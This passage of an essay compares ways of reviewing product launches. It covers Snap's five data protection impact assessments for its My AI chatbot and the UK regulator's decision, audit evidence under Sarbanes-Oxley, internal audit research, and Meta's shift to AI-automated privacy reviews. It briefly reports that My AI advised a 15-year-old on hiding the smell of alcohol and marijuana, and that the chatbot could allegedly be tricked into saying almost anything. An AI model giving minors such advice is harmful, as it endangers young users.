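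Some of the people who would have to use the template worry about the extra work. CEDPO's *EDPB DPIA Consultation Response*, from a European confederation of data protection officers' associations, warns that some fields could become very burdensome "without necessarily improving the analysis". It suggests separating the core questions from those needed only for complicated or riskier processing. A group of data protection officers of several EU institutions (2026) objects that a question on why a DPIA is necessary could duplicate the record that controllers already keep of their screening. These objections deserve some weight because many respondents to the survey by Hansen and colleagues already lacked time, and an author in a hurry may copy old answers into a longer form.

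At the end of the template, the author records one of four decisions: abandon the processing, consult the authority, proceed as planned, or proceed on certain conditions. A senior official, such as the chief executive, must also formally approve the DPIA as complete, so a product team can't sign it off alone. But approving a DPIA as complete is different from judging its risks acceptable. The author must give reasons for most of the earlier answers, but justifying the final decision is optional in the draft.

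## Five risk assessments for one chatbot: Snap's My AI

A signature on a DPIA doesn't prove that anyone read it closely. Outsiders can rarely look into this, but Snap's five DPIAs for a single chatbot are an exception. Snap runs Snapchat, a messaging app popular with teenagers, and the chatbot, My AI, uses OpenAI's GPT models. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), challenged the first four versions, accepted the fifth, and published a detailed comparison. The UK's rules on DPIAs are still nearly identical to the EU's, according to the privacy lawyer Ruth Boardman in *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs*.

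### Three days from assessment to launch

The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | Snap begins to consider a generative AI feature |
| 24 February | Snap completes the first DPIA |
| 27 February | Snap launches My AI for subscribers to Snapchat+, its paid service |
| 13 April | Second version |
| 19 April | Snap releases My AI to all UK users |
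| 19 and 26 May | Third and fourth versions |
| 6 October | The ICO issues a preliminary enforcement notice |
| 22 November | Snap sends the ICO the fifth version |
| 21 May 2024 | The ICO announces its decision |

The first version of the risk assessment is dated a Friday, and Snapchat+ subscribers got My AI the following Monday. Snap sometimes uses Snapchat+ to see how its keenest users react to a new feature. In March 2023, children aged 13 to 17 made up about 25% of the UK subscribers who used Snapchat each day, and about 35% of My AI's daily users before the general release.

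Snap asked the ICO for a meeting in March and put My AI on the draft agenda, but they didn't meet until 20 April, the day after the general release. When the ICO then asked for the DPIA, Snap called it a "live document" and said it would rather start by answering some general questions about generative AI that the ICO had published. The ICO formally demanded every version on 19 May. Snap supplied the fourth version a week later, redacted copies of the other three on 31 May, and unredacted copies of all four on 5 June.

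### What happens to a user's messages

Snap illustrated the processing in the first four versions with the example of a user who asks where to find the best Mexican food in town and gets local recommendations. The example fairly describes one use of My AI, but it doesn't reveal much about what happens to the user's data.

The ICO provisionally found that Snap hadn't adequately explained how it used conversations for advertising and personalisation, or how long it kept each type of data. Snap also hadn't stated how many people used the chatbot, and in the fourth version of its assessment it referred readers to its data science team for the latest numbers. It hadn't clearly described the sensitive data involved, although the ICO cited Snap's own log of problems with My AI's answers as evidence that Snap was processing data about users' ethnic origin and sexual orientation.

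In the fifth version, Snap explained the processing step by step. When a user writes to My AI, Snap sends OpenAI the message along with some earlier messages, short summaries of past conversations, the user's age range and, if the user shares their location, their city or region. If the message suggests that the user might want to buy something, Snap also sends it and My AI's answer to Microsoft, which supplies an advert. A teenager's message may therefore reach three companies. Snap keeps conversations until the user deletes them or closes the account.

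The ICO objected that Snap's assessment of necessity and proportionality hadn't considered how a chatbot differs from a search box, particularly whether people would tell a chatbot more. Snap considered this in the fifth version and concluded that users would "if anything" be more tentative with My AI. This conclusion is debatable, since people were already sharing sensitive data with My AI and an internal Snap document described it as an "AI best friend".

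The ICO accepted that Snap had now considered the question, but expressly declined to endorse Snap's answer. It cited a High Court ruling that a DPIA requires reasonable judgement based on reasonable enquiry, and that an organisation fails if its approach is demonstrably false or clearly lacking. Under this standard, a DPIA can be compliant even if its conclusion is doubtful.

### Ratings without reasons

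In the early versions, Snap assessed the risks in a table, with a word or so each for likelihood, severity and overall level. It wrote that the general risks would be "compounded" for 13 to 17-year-olds, and rated the likelihood of harm to them as "probable", its severity as "significant" and the overall risk as "high", but gave no reasons. The ICO called this assessment "cursory". It also provisionally found that Snap had failed to assess three risks: advertising aimed at teenagers, the large-scale processing of sensitive data, and the chance that users, especially teenagers, wouldn't understand what happened to their data.

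The fifth version covered seven main risks, with reasons for each rating. One risk was that teenagers might share too much with My AI or rely on it for emotional support, and become isolated. Snap also went through the 15 principles of the ICO's code on designing online services for children, and explained which other safeguards it had considered and rejected. It rated the risk that My AI would show teenagers unsuitable content, including adverts, as high before safeguards and medium after. The rating for the risk that teenagers wouldn't understand how My AI used their data fell from high to low with safeguards.

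Even with reasons given, the ratings weren't fully consistent. Snap described the risks from unsuitable content and sensitive data as both "probable" and "significant", but rated the first high and the second medium before safeguards. For sensitive data, "probable" may have meant only that people would share it, not that anyone would be harmed. In its decision, the ICO didn't comment on the difference.

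### Safeguards and a missing warning

Snap wrote the first version before the subscriber launch and the second before the general release. According to the ICO's provisional findings, neither contained extra safeguards for teenagers, even though Snap had rated the risk to them as higher. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025), from a lawsuit against Snap, cites a press report on tests with underage accounts, published on 15 March 2023, before the second version. In one test, My AI advised a 15-year-old on how to hide the smell of alcohol and marijuana.

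In the fifth version, Snap listed several safeguards for teenagers. It instructed My AI to answer appropriately for a user's age, using the lower of the age the user declared and the age Snap had inferred. It also told teenagers to speak to an adult if they were unsure about an answer, let parents see whether their child was using the chatbot, and tried to stop My AI from writing essays for them. Snap had told the ICO in July 2023 that it passed information about users' ages to OpenAI, so the fifth version was partly a better record of what the company already did.

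The investigation seems to have changed one safeguard in the product itself. In the first three versions of the DPIA, Snap relied on a notice that told people using My AI for the first time not to share confidential or sensitive information. It later moved this warning to a support page, which a teenager has little reason to visit. The fourth version reflected the move but didn't explain it. After the preliminary enforcement notice, Snap revised its notice to users again, and Boardman describes the warning as reinstated. The revised notice reached iPhones on 18 December and Android phones on 22 December, about four weeks after the date from which the ICO considered the DPIA compliant.

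In the early versions, Snap had also claimed that its internal policies virtually eliminated the risk of anyone tracking users' conversations, without explaining them. In the fifth version, it described specific measures, such as limits on which employees could see conversations.

### The high risk that four versions recorded

In each of the first four versions, Snap recorded the residual risk to 13- to 17-year-olds as "high" and marked it as "accepted". Taken at face value, the "high" rating meant Snap had to consult the ICO before launch, which could have delayed My AI by weeks or months, but Snap didn't consult it.

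Snap told the ICO that the rating was a mistake. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said that Snap had decided, in a series of meetings from 22 to 24 February 2023, that its safeguards had reduced the risk to medium. According to the executive, the first DPIA recorded this incorrectly and later versions repeated the error "without anyone in the team noticing". The ICO remarked that an error of this importance had appeared four times in a process that Snap called "careful, thorough and rigorous". But it accepted the explanation and concluded that Snap had not broken the duty to consult.

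The ICO made no finding about how closely anyone at Snap had read the DPIA. If Snap's explanation is right, though, it is reasonable to infer that nobody checked the table carefully between February and late May, because the high residual risk to children, probably the most important entry, was still there when Snap sent the fourth version to the ICO. Alternatively, people may have read the DPIA but paid little attention to the ratings because they had already made the decision in meetings. Either way, Snap went ahead with the launch despite a rating that should have stopped it.

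The later correction was very much in Snap's interest, but the ICO considered the evidence and rejected the idea that Snap had really meant "high" and changed its mind once it saw the legal consequences. The direction of the error also supports Snap to some extent, because a company trying to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to overstate the risk to children in its own file.

Boardman suggests an automated process to make sure someone checks any DPIA with a high residual risk. This would catch both clerical errors and correct high ratings, as long as the person checking doesn't assume by default that "high" is a typing mistake.

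### Snap's defence

Snap argued that the DPIA was only part of its review and that its detailed privacy and risk assessments were in separate internal documents, which it called "Quips". It had at first redacted the links to them, fearing that disclosure could endanger its data security. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, Snap said after the preliminary notice that My AI had been through "a robust legal and privacy review process". When the case closed, a spokesperson maintained that Snap had carefully assessed the risks but accepted that the assessment "could have been more clearly documented". According to Turner's *What's Happening With ICO's Investigation Into Snapchat's 'My AI'?*, Snap had changed its procedures worldwide in response.

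This defence is plausible, since a company can do good work and write it up badly. The ICO asked for the internal reviews but didn't describe their quality in its decision, so outsiders can't judge how thorough they were. Even good reviews would be little help to an executive or regulator who had only the DPIA.

In Pinsent Masons' *Snapchat case a blueprint for regulator engagement on AI*, Malcolm Dowden praises Snap for engaging constructively with the investigation and persuading the ICO to change its mind on several points. His praise is fair for the period after October 2023, but it fits less well with the previous spring, when the ICO had to issue a formal demand to get the DPIA.

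### What the ICO decided

The October findings were provisional, and the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) warned against concluding from them that Snap had broken the law. The proposed enforcement notice would have made Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until the ICO confirmed in writing that a revised DPIA complied.

The ICO never issued that notice. In May 2024, it found that Snap had a compliant DPIA as of 22 November 2023 and concluded that there were no grounds for enforcement. By 22 November, UK subscribers had been using My AI for almost nine months. The ICO made no final finding on whether the first four versions of the DPIA had met the legal requirements. Boardman points out that an enforcement notice is meant to correct a continuing problem, whereas fines and reprimands can address past conduct. In the ICO's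 *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), Stephen Almond, who oversaw the case, called the investigation a "warning shot for industry".

### Whether My AI became safer

The investigation is good evidence that an outside reader can get a company to write a much better assessment. It is weaker evidence about how companies normally behave, because Snap wrote the fifth version under threat of having to withdraw the product from the UK. It is also not a clear case of a product team approving its own system, because senior executives were involved in the decision to introduce My AI, according to a list Snap gave the ICO.

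The ICO's decision also covered the DPIA, not how My AI behaved in tests. Dowden warns that the decision isn't an "all clear" for the chatbot. In January 2025, eight months after the ICO closed its case, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) referred a complaint about My AI to the Justice Department, alleging risks and harms to young users. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025) gives no details of these harms. Snap replied that the FTC lacked concrete evidence and that My AI had "rigorous safety and privacy processes", according to Reuters' *US FTC refers complaint about Snapchat use of AI chatbot* (2025).

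Utah's lawsuit is more directly about the launch. News From The States' *Previously redacted details in Utah's Snapchat lawsuit are now public* (2025) reports Utah's claim that senior engineering managers at Snap called the rollout "reckless" because My AI had not been tested enough. Employees allegedly warned that the chatbot "can be tricked into saying just about anything". Snap says it has added safety and privacy protections since the launch. West Virginia sued in November 2026 and also alleges that Snap tested My AI only briefly before releasing it to minors, according to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat My AI Chatbot* (2026). Neither state has proved these claims in court.

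If the managers did say this, some people at Snap had doubts about the testing, and a better-written DPIA might have made whoever approved the launch aware of them. But even if every allegation is true, the allegations don't establish whether My AI was safer in December 2023 than in May. To find that out, someone would have needed to ask it the same questions from the same teenage test accounts in both months and compare the answers.

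## What an independent checker finds that managers miss

The ICO judged Snap's paperwork but didn't test the chatbot. In American financial reporting, managers assess their own company's controls and an outside auditor often has to test them too, so researchers can compare what each side found. This is probably the best-measured comparison of self-assessment with independent review. It is only an analogy for launch reviews, because bookkeeping procedures are easier to test than a chatbot's effect on job applicants.

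### Independence, objectivity and competence

Independence depends on who built the system and who reports to whom, so an outsider can often confirm it from staff records. Objectivity and competence are harder to see. Ege (2013), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, quotes the IIA's definition of objectivity, "an unbiased mental attitude". Competence means having the knowledge and skills the work requires.

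Suppose the job site's board sends an internal auditor to examine the chatbot. The auditor has never worked on it and reports only to the board, but hopes to get a job under the head of product next spring. This auditor is independent but may not be objective. A colleague with no such hopes has spent twenty years checking expense claims, and doesn't think to test the chatbot with an application in clumsy English. The colleague is independent and objective, but not competent for this job. An engineer on the product team finds the fault and reports it, even though this will delay the team's launch. The engineer is competent and objective, but not independent.

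A company with enough engineers who speak up about problems might not need independent reviewers, but it can't tell in advance which engineers will. Independent reviewers have fewer reasons to keep quiet, though independence doesn't make them better at testing.

### Which companies need an attestation

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 404 covers internal controls over financial reporting, which are the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate. For example, a company may require a second person to approve every large payment.

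The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and investigations for Congress, reviewed the section in its report *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025). According to the report, section 404(a) requires the managers of every public company to assess its controls each year and publish their conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to test the controls and give its own opinion, called the attestation. Managers can't call the controls effective if there is a material weakness, meaning a fault that could let a significant error into the accounts.

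Many companies are exempt from the second requirement, depending mostly on their revenue and public float (the value of the shares that public investors hold).

| Type of company | Managers assess the controls | Auditor attests |
|---|---|---|
| Public float under $75 million | Yes | No |
| Public float of $75 million to $700 million, revenue under $100 million | Yes | No |
| Public float of $75 million to $700 million, revenue of $100 million or more | Yes | Yes |
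| Public float of $700 million or more | Yes | Yes |
| "Emerging growth company" with revenue under $1.235 billion, for up to five years | Yes | No |

An exempt company still needs an outside auditor for its accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, has proposed widening the exemption. Its proposal, *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), explains that the auditor must learn how the relevant controls work and report any serious weakness it happens to find to the managers and the board's audit committee. Studies of the exemption therefore compare a full outside check with a partial one, and probably understate the effect of having no outside check at all.

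The full check is expensive. GAO found that audit fees at 98 companies rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost their exemption from it.

### Early evidence in favour of attestation

Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham studied samples from several audit firms in 2004 and 2005, when larger companies had just begun to need attestations. According to *Why We Need Independent Auditors*, a summary from Bentley University, where both worked, auditors rather than managers found 72% of the deficiencies in the companies' controls. Managers often rated the deficiencies they did find as less severe than the auditors did. Many companies with favourable opinions also had numerous flaws, so the published opinions understated how much the auditors had found.

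The 72% is a share of the deficiencies that managers or auditors found. It leaves out any that both missed, so it isn't the auditors' success rate. Managers were new to the task, and some may have searched less carefully because they knew an auditor was coming, just as a developer may count on a change board to catch mistakes. Some of the early testing may also have been excessive. In 2007 the body that oversees auditors adopted a new standard, partly to remove procedures it considered unnecessary.

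The disagreement over severity fits the valuation experiments, in which agents sincerely favoured their own side. But auditors have a reason to err towards higher severity ratings, because they may be blamed if they call a serious weakness minor. We can't tell from Bedard and Graham's figures which side was right. The disagreement matters for launches because a low rating can spare a team further scrutiny, as it can with DPIAs.

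Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated what the exemption saved and cost from 2007 to 2014:

| Effect of the exemption | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Audit fees that exempt companies saved | $388 million |
| Lower operating performance at companies that didn't fix weak controls | $719 million |
| Fall in market value that came late because companies didn't disclose weak controls | $935 million |

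On these figures, the $719 million in lost performance alone was nearly twice the savings. Adding the $935 million to it would be misleading, because that is a different kind of cost. If a company hides weak controls, its shares stay overpriced until investors find out. People who buy in the meantime pay too much, but those who sell to them gain, and the price would have fallen anyway.

The estimates also depend on inferring which companies had misreported their controls, because there was no auditor's opinion to compare with the managers' report. A company that doesn't fix its controls may be badly run in other ways, so an attestation might not have recovered the whole $719 million.

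Ge and colleagues also found that shareholders of every exempt company benefited from lower fees, but only shareholders of the companies that misreported bore the costs. A company that drops independent review of its launches might similarly save a little on nearly every launch and lose a lot on a few.

### A later exemption that did no visible harm

In 2020 the SEC exempted most companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019, revised 2024) compares how companies just below the revenue limit changed after the exemption with how companies just above it changed over the same period. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as the pandemic, should cancel out.

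The study found no evidence that the exempt companies had got worse on any of three measures, which were material weaknesses, misstatements in the accounts and abnormal accruals. Abnormal accruals are accounting adjustments larger than a company's business would normally explain, and managers can use them to make profits look better.

This is stronger evidence in some ways than the earlier studies, because it is more recent and companies on either side of a revenue limit are more alike than large and small companies in general. The result for material weaknesses is the least convincing of the three, because once a company is exempt, the count depends on its managers' reports. If controls got worse and managers also became less likely to notice, the number of reported weaknesses might stay the same. The results for misstatements and accruals are harder to explain away in this way.

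The effects may also take time to appear. When the SEC considered exempting more companies in 2026, it expected any change in their controls to be gradual, because auditors had tested those controls recently. Auditors had also recently tested the controls of many companies that became exempt in 2020.

McCallen and colleagues found that newly exempt companies rarely paid for an attestation voluntarily, and concluded that these companies didn't think it was worth the cost. The SEC estimates that less than 6% of all exempt companies paid for one voluntarily in 2024, but warns that a company may ignore benefits to others, such as greater confidence among investors. Similarly, a product team's decision not to ask for an independent review would be weak evidence against such reviews, because rejected applicants, not the team, bear most of the harm.

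Managers who have had their controls tested can be more positive about attestation. Alexander and colleagues (2013), whose survey the SEC cites, asked corporate insiders about it in 2008 and 2009. Respondents thought the benefits outweighed the costs, especially once they had some experience with it, although fewer people answered that question than answered others in the survey.

### How often companies and auditors get it wrong

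GAO also examined restatements, in which companies correct accounts they have already published. It reports these average rates, which the SEC calculated for 2014 to 2016:

| Type of company | Auditor attests | Companies with a material restatement each year |
|---|---|---|
| Small, excluding emerging growth companies | No | 2.5% |
| Medium-sized, excluding emerging growth companies | Yes | 2.7% |
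| Largest | Yes | 1.5% |
| Emerging growth companies | No | 4.0% |

Small exempt companies had about the same restatement rate as medium-sized ones, which suggests that attestation was not the main influence on restatements. Emerging growth companies had the highest rate, but they are also generally young and may still be setting up their accounting departments.

Later figures look worse for exempt companies, but they also need careful interpretation. In 2021, exempt companies made up 49% of all filers and accounted for 77% of restatements. However, 60% of those restatements came from special purpose acquisition companies, which raise money from investors to buy another business.

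GAO took its own random sample of 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt companies in it, 41 (73%) reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 others (59%). GAO warns against generalising from this sample, and the gap could plausibly be due to chance. Every company in the sample had restated its accounts, so the sample also can't show whether exempt companies restate more often.

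Auditors also miss many problems. Radu and Zanella (2023), whose results GAO summarises, looked at companies that later had to restate their accounts. For 34% of them, the auditor had given an unfavourable opinion on the controls during the misstated period or the year before. The other 66% had a favourable opinion, which the auditor revised only after the problem became public. Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017) found that auditors had reported material weaknesses before only 36 of 127 frauds, or 28%.

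To calculate discriminating power from these shares, we would also need to know how often auditors object to the controls of companies with sound accounts. If we assume, for illustration, that they object 5% of the time, Radu and Zanella's result would imply a power of 0.29. That is much better than a rubber stamp, but far below what investors might expect from a professional who has tested the controls.

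### Why the results differ

The two studies covered different kinds of company. The 2020 exemption suits firms such as biotechnology companies, which may spend years developing a drug before they sell anything. A company with few sales has few to record incorrectly. When the SEC adopted the exemption, it pointed out that low-revenue companies restated their accounts relatively rarely and that their market value depended less on their current financial statements. McCallen and colleagues therefore tested the exemption among companies where an independent checker probably had least to find. Their result doesn't contradict the estimate by Ge and colleagues, which covers an earlier period and isn't limited to companies just below a revenue limit.

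The audit that exempt companies still get has also changed. Auditors now have to consider a company's controls when they audit its accounts, even if they don't give an opinion on the controls. The SEC thinks this may have reduced both the extra cost and the extra benefit of an attestation since the 2000s, when researchers collected much of the evidence. Bedard and Graham's 72% may therefore be too high for a company today.

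Comparing averages can also miss serious harm at a few companies. If most exempt companies have honest and capable managers, their accounts will stay accurate without an attestation, and the average may show no change even if a handful of companies now conceal a serious weakness. Ge and colleagues traced the costs of exemption to such a minority.

The burden also depends on company size. According to the SEC's summary of Zhang (2007), very small companies, with a median market value of $22 million, gained 1.3% in market value when they got a longer delay in the attestation rule, compared with those that got a shorter one. Among companies with a median value of $509 million, there was no significant difference. An attestation may help both kinds of company, but the fee takes a larger share of a small company's income.

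The SEC's 2026 proposal would extend the exemption to about 1,600 more companies, around 60% of those that still need an attestation. A company would need one only after five years of public reporting and two consecutive years with a public float of at least $2 billion. The SEC argues that the newly exempt companies are larger and better established than those already exempt, and that investors and analysts watch them more closely. It concedes in a footnote that their controls may be strong partly because auditors have been testing them.

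Georgiev (2026), a law professor who wrote to the SEC about the proposal, supports simpler rules but objects to how broad the exemption would be. It would cover GE Vernova, an energy company that separated from General Electric, because the company hasn't reported separately for five years. GE Vernova has about 75,000 employees and a public float of $144 billion. McCallen and colleagues' result is weak evidence about companies like this, whose revenue is about 380 times the limit they studied.

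By analogy, independent review should add most to a launch when a lot could go wrong, the team has reasons not to look for problems, and nobody else is likely to notice them. The job site's chatbot meets all three conditions, while a change of font meets none. Others are unlikely to notice the chatbot's mistakes because each employer sees only its own summaries and rejected applicants never see theirs.

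### Internal audit and management misconduct

Internal audit is in some ways closer to a launch review, because the checkers work for the company and can examine any of its activities, not just its accounts.

*Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?* (Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues, 2020) compared business units that had gone through an internal audit with similar units of the same company that hadn't. The heads of the audited units reported a larger fall in risk and a larger rise in performance. A general improvement in the company can't explain the difference, because both groups were in the same company over the same period.

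The evidence is weaker because the ratings came from the managers of those units. A manager who has just spent weeks answering an auditor's questions may not want to report that nothing improved. An audit could also make the ratings worse by alerting managers to risks they had overlooked. To find out whether the units became safer, somebody would have to count their later losses, accidents or errors.

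Ege used a more objective outcome, misconduct that authorities or investors had pursued publicly. This included alleged fraud and foreign bribery in government cases, and conduct that led to settled shareholder lawsuits. In survey data covering 617 companies from 2000 to 2009, heads of internal audit described their departments. Ege combined the auditors' experience, certificates and training with the department's size, its reporting lines and its use as a training ground for managers.

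Companies with better internal audit were less likely to have misconduct, even after Ege accounted for the quality of their boards, audit committees and outside auditors. With other factors at their average, when internal audit quality was one standard deviation higher, the likelihood of misconduct was 0.5 percentage points lower, from a base of 1.6%. When Ege separated the internal auditors' competence from their objectivity, only competence was significantly associated with less misconduct.

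Honest managers may simply hire better auditors. Ege tried to address this by looking at companies before and after their misconduct became public. During the misconduct, they had less competent internal auditors than similar companies, and afterwards they seem to have hired more experienced and better qualified ones. This suggests boards believe competent auditors help, but doesn't prove that the auditors do. Ege could also count only misconduct that somebody had discovered.

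The lack of a significant result for objectivity doesn't mean that bias is harmless, because Ege had to infer objectivity from things like reporting lines, which can be misleading. A survey would record one company's head of internal audit as independent because he "technically" reported to the audit committee's chair, but a committee member quoted by Ege said, "In reality, he reports to the CEO."

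Reporting to the board can even make auditors less candid. Norman and colleagues (2010), whose experiment Ege describes, found that internal auditors rated the risk of fraud lower when they reported directly to the audit committee than when they reported to management. The auditors feared that the committee would overreact and that managers would retaliate. A board that wants honest reports from its auditors therefore has to protect them from managers as well as let them report to it directly.

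### When auditors have to report their own failures

A reviewer who helps design a safeguard may later have to report that it failed. *Internal audit involvement in Enterprise Risk Management* (de Zwaan, Stewart and Subramaniam, 2009) reports an experiment with 117 certified auditors in Australia that tested how this affects internal auditors.

Each participant read about a fictional construction company. One of its internal audit staff had discovered a serious breakdown in the procedures for managing risk. Company policy required the chief internal auditor, Tim, to report it to the audit committee, but he could instead fix it quietly. Participants rated how likely he was to report it, from 1 (highly unlikely) to 9 (highly likely). The researchers asked about Tim because people tend to answer sensitive questions more honestly when the questions are about someone else.

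They varied two facts about Tim's situation. In some versions he had only checked how the company managed its risks, while in others he had also imposed procedures and made decisions about risks himself. His audit committee was either strong and closely involved in his work, or weaker and more distant. The average ratings were:

| | Tim had mostly checked others' work | Tim had helped to run risk management |
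|---|---|---|
| Strong audit committee | 7.11 | 5.32 |
| Weaker audit committee | 7.30 | 5.06 |

Tim's involvement lowered the overall average from 7.19 to 5.17, a large and statistically significant drop. The strength of the audit committee made no significant difference. The researchers had expected a close relationship with the committee to give Tim the confidence to admit a failure, but they acknowledge that a strong committee might be less forgiving of one. Participants thought that even the strong committee was unlikely to discover the breakdown by itself.

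These are auditors' opinions about an invented colleague, not records of what auditors did. Only 39% of the auditors contacted took part, and they filled in the questionnaire unsupervised. But they had worked as auditors for an average of nearly 13 years, so they presumably know what tempts other auditors.

Mixing these roles is also common. The researchers cite a 2005 global survey in which internal audit had the main responsibility for risk management at 36% of organisations. Some of their own participants had at least limited responsibility for deciding how to respond to risks, which the IIA says internal auditors shouldn't do.

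The experiment suggests that a good reporting line won't fully correct for a launch reviewer's involvement in the design. A privacy engineer who spends a year with a chatbot team may give excellent advice, but someone else should check whether the safeguards work.

### Auditors who move into management

Some companies hire promising people as internal auditors to train them for later jobs in management. These auditors learn how the whole company works, but they may soon need the goodwill of the managers whose units they audit.

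Ege summarises two papers on this practice. Messier and colleagues (2011) linked it to higher fees for outside auditors, and Christ and colleagues (2012) to a higher risk of errors or manipulation in the accounts. Both findings may reflect that auditors who expect to become managers are less objective. The higher fees could mean that outside auditors trusted the internal auditors' work less and did more of the testing themselves.

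Carcello and colleagues got a more favourable result when they compared audited and unaudited units. Companies that used internal audit as a training ground reported greater reductions in risk and better overall performance.

Both results may be correct, because the researchers measured different things. Auditors who expect to run a business unit one day may give its managers very useful advice about late deliveries or wasted stock, but still be reluctant to challenge how those managers report their profits. The training programme may also attract more talented people. But the favourable result again rests on the unit heads' ratings, and a lenient audit might give a manager the impression that the risks had fallen. The higher audit fees are harder to dismiss, because they didn't depend on the audited managers' opinions. However, a company that uses internal audit for training may differ from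 others in ways that also make its accounts riskier.

The dispute is mainly about where auditors go next, so it bears only indirectly on whether launch reviewers should come from product teams. There is a good case for recruiting some reviewers from those teams, because former product engineers know how teams build and test software, and competence was the quality that Ege linked to less misconduct. The experiment with Tim is a reason not to let them review products they helped to build, and the evidence on training grounds is a reason not to let product managers control their next job.

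The job site could follow both rules by hiring an engineer from another product for its review unit and letting the board decide the engineer's pay and promotion. Following both would be harder if the engineer planned to return to product work after two years, because the head of product would then be a likely future boss.

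## Approval by questionnaire and software at Meta

Reviewers who understand a product and don't answer to its managers are expensive, and a company with thousands of launches a year needs many of them. At Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, people did nearly all the launch reviews until 2025. The company then began using software to assess most launches from a questionnaire that the product team fills in.

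### The duty to review every launch

Meta has to review its launches for privacy because of a long dispute with the FTC. In 2012 the company, then called Facebook, settled a complaint that it had shared users' information more widely than it had promised. In 2019 the US government alleged that Facebook had broken that settlement, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept stricter terms. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) sets out those terms.

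Meta must now conduct a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice. The review must cover the risks to users' information, the safeguards, and whether users get proper notice and, where necessary, give consent. Meta must also record the outcome, such as approval, conditional approval or rejection.

If a launch poses a material risk, Meta has to write a fuller report. This applies, for example, to completely new products, products for minors, and products that use health, financial or biometric information. The report must list any other safeguards the company knew about and explain why it didn't adopt them.

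The review provision doesn't specify who must do the review, so the reviewer need not be human or from outside the product team. It also covers only the privacy and security of users' information, so a feature could pass a flawless privacy review and still show teenagers harmful videos. Meta's reviews of youth safety and harmful content go beyond what the provision requires.

The order requires an outside assessor, approved by the FTC, to examine the whole privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The assessor may not base any finding mainly on what Meta's managers assert, a rule that addresses the weakness Waldman found in Google's first privacy assessment. The assessor also gets a list of all Meta's privacy decisions each quarter, and Meta can't dismiss the assessor unless a committee of independent directors agrees.

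### The assessor's findings and the dispute over them

The first assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, examined six months of the new programme, up to April 2021. It found that the foundations were in place but that "substantial additional work is required", according to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*. That document has a section on Meta's privacy reviews, but the FTC blacked out the findings, so the public can't tell what was wrong with the reviews of individual launches.

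Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for products, published a gentler summary in 2021, *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*. According to Protti, the assessor wanted the privacy organisation to be a more effective independent overseer and Meta to strengthen its safeguards with more automation. Meta's later changes followed the advice on automation more obviously than the advice on independence.

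The FTC issued its order to show cause in May 2023, giving Meta the chance to explain why the agency shouldn't change an existing order. The FTC alleged that Meta had failed to set up an effective privacy programme. It proposed to stop Meta from making money from minors' data, and from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme had no material gaps. Insurance Journal reported that Meta called the proceeding a "political stunt".

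The FTC also cited coding errors in Messenger Kids, an app for children under 13. Meta had promised that children could talk only to contacts their parents had approved. But from June 2018 to July 2019, when a child started a group chat on Android, the app didn't check whether the other members were approved to chat with each other, so some children exchanged messages with people their parents hadn't approved.

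Meta (2024) replied that gaps are normal in a young programme, that most of them concerned procedures it had adopted voluntarily, and that it had since fixed them all. It pointed out that the FTC hadn't connected any gap to harm to users. Meta also argued that it had found the Messenger Kids errors itself, corrected them quickly and told the FTC about them before the 2020 order existed.

One of Meta's experts, the former deputy attorney general Larry Thompson, added that an assessment that found no gaps would be more alarming than one that found some. That is fair, since an assessor who finds nothing may not have looked very hard. But then neither side can use the number of gaps to show whether the programme worked or how many unsafe launches the reviews stopped.

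The case has since become a dispute over who may change the 2020 order. Meta brought a separate suit on constitutional grounds, but in March 2024 a federal appeals court refused to pause the FTC's proceeding, Fortune (2024) reported. In the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025), the commissioners concluded that they have the authority to modify orders to which companies have consented. Meta maintains that only the federal court that approved the settlement can do so. In May 2025 the appeals court sent that question back to the judge who had approved the settlement, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*.

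The question was still unresolved in November 2026, when Meta's lawyer argued in federal court in Washington that the court had exclusive jurisdiction (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). The pause on new products remains a proposal, and the duty to review every launch still applies.

### From questionnaire to launch

While that dispute continued, Meta changed how it does the reviews. In 2025 NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* described the new process, based on internal documents and interviews with current and former employees:

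1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases it receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the areas of risk and what the team must do about them.
3. The team carries out these requirements and verifies that it has met them.
4. People review some projects, for instance if the risks are new or the team wants more advice. Human review used to be the default, but now the team decides whether to ask for it.
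5. The team launches the product. Meta told NPR that it audits the automated decisions on projects that no person assessed.

Under the old process, a team couldn't release an update to users until the risk assessors had approved it. According to the documents, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

This is delegated approval, because Meta sets the limits through the software and can presumably change them or withdraw the permission. Unlike in plain self-approval, the team doesn't write its own list of requirements. But it still describes the launch, checks its own safeguards, and usually decides whether anyone else gets involved.

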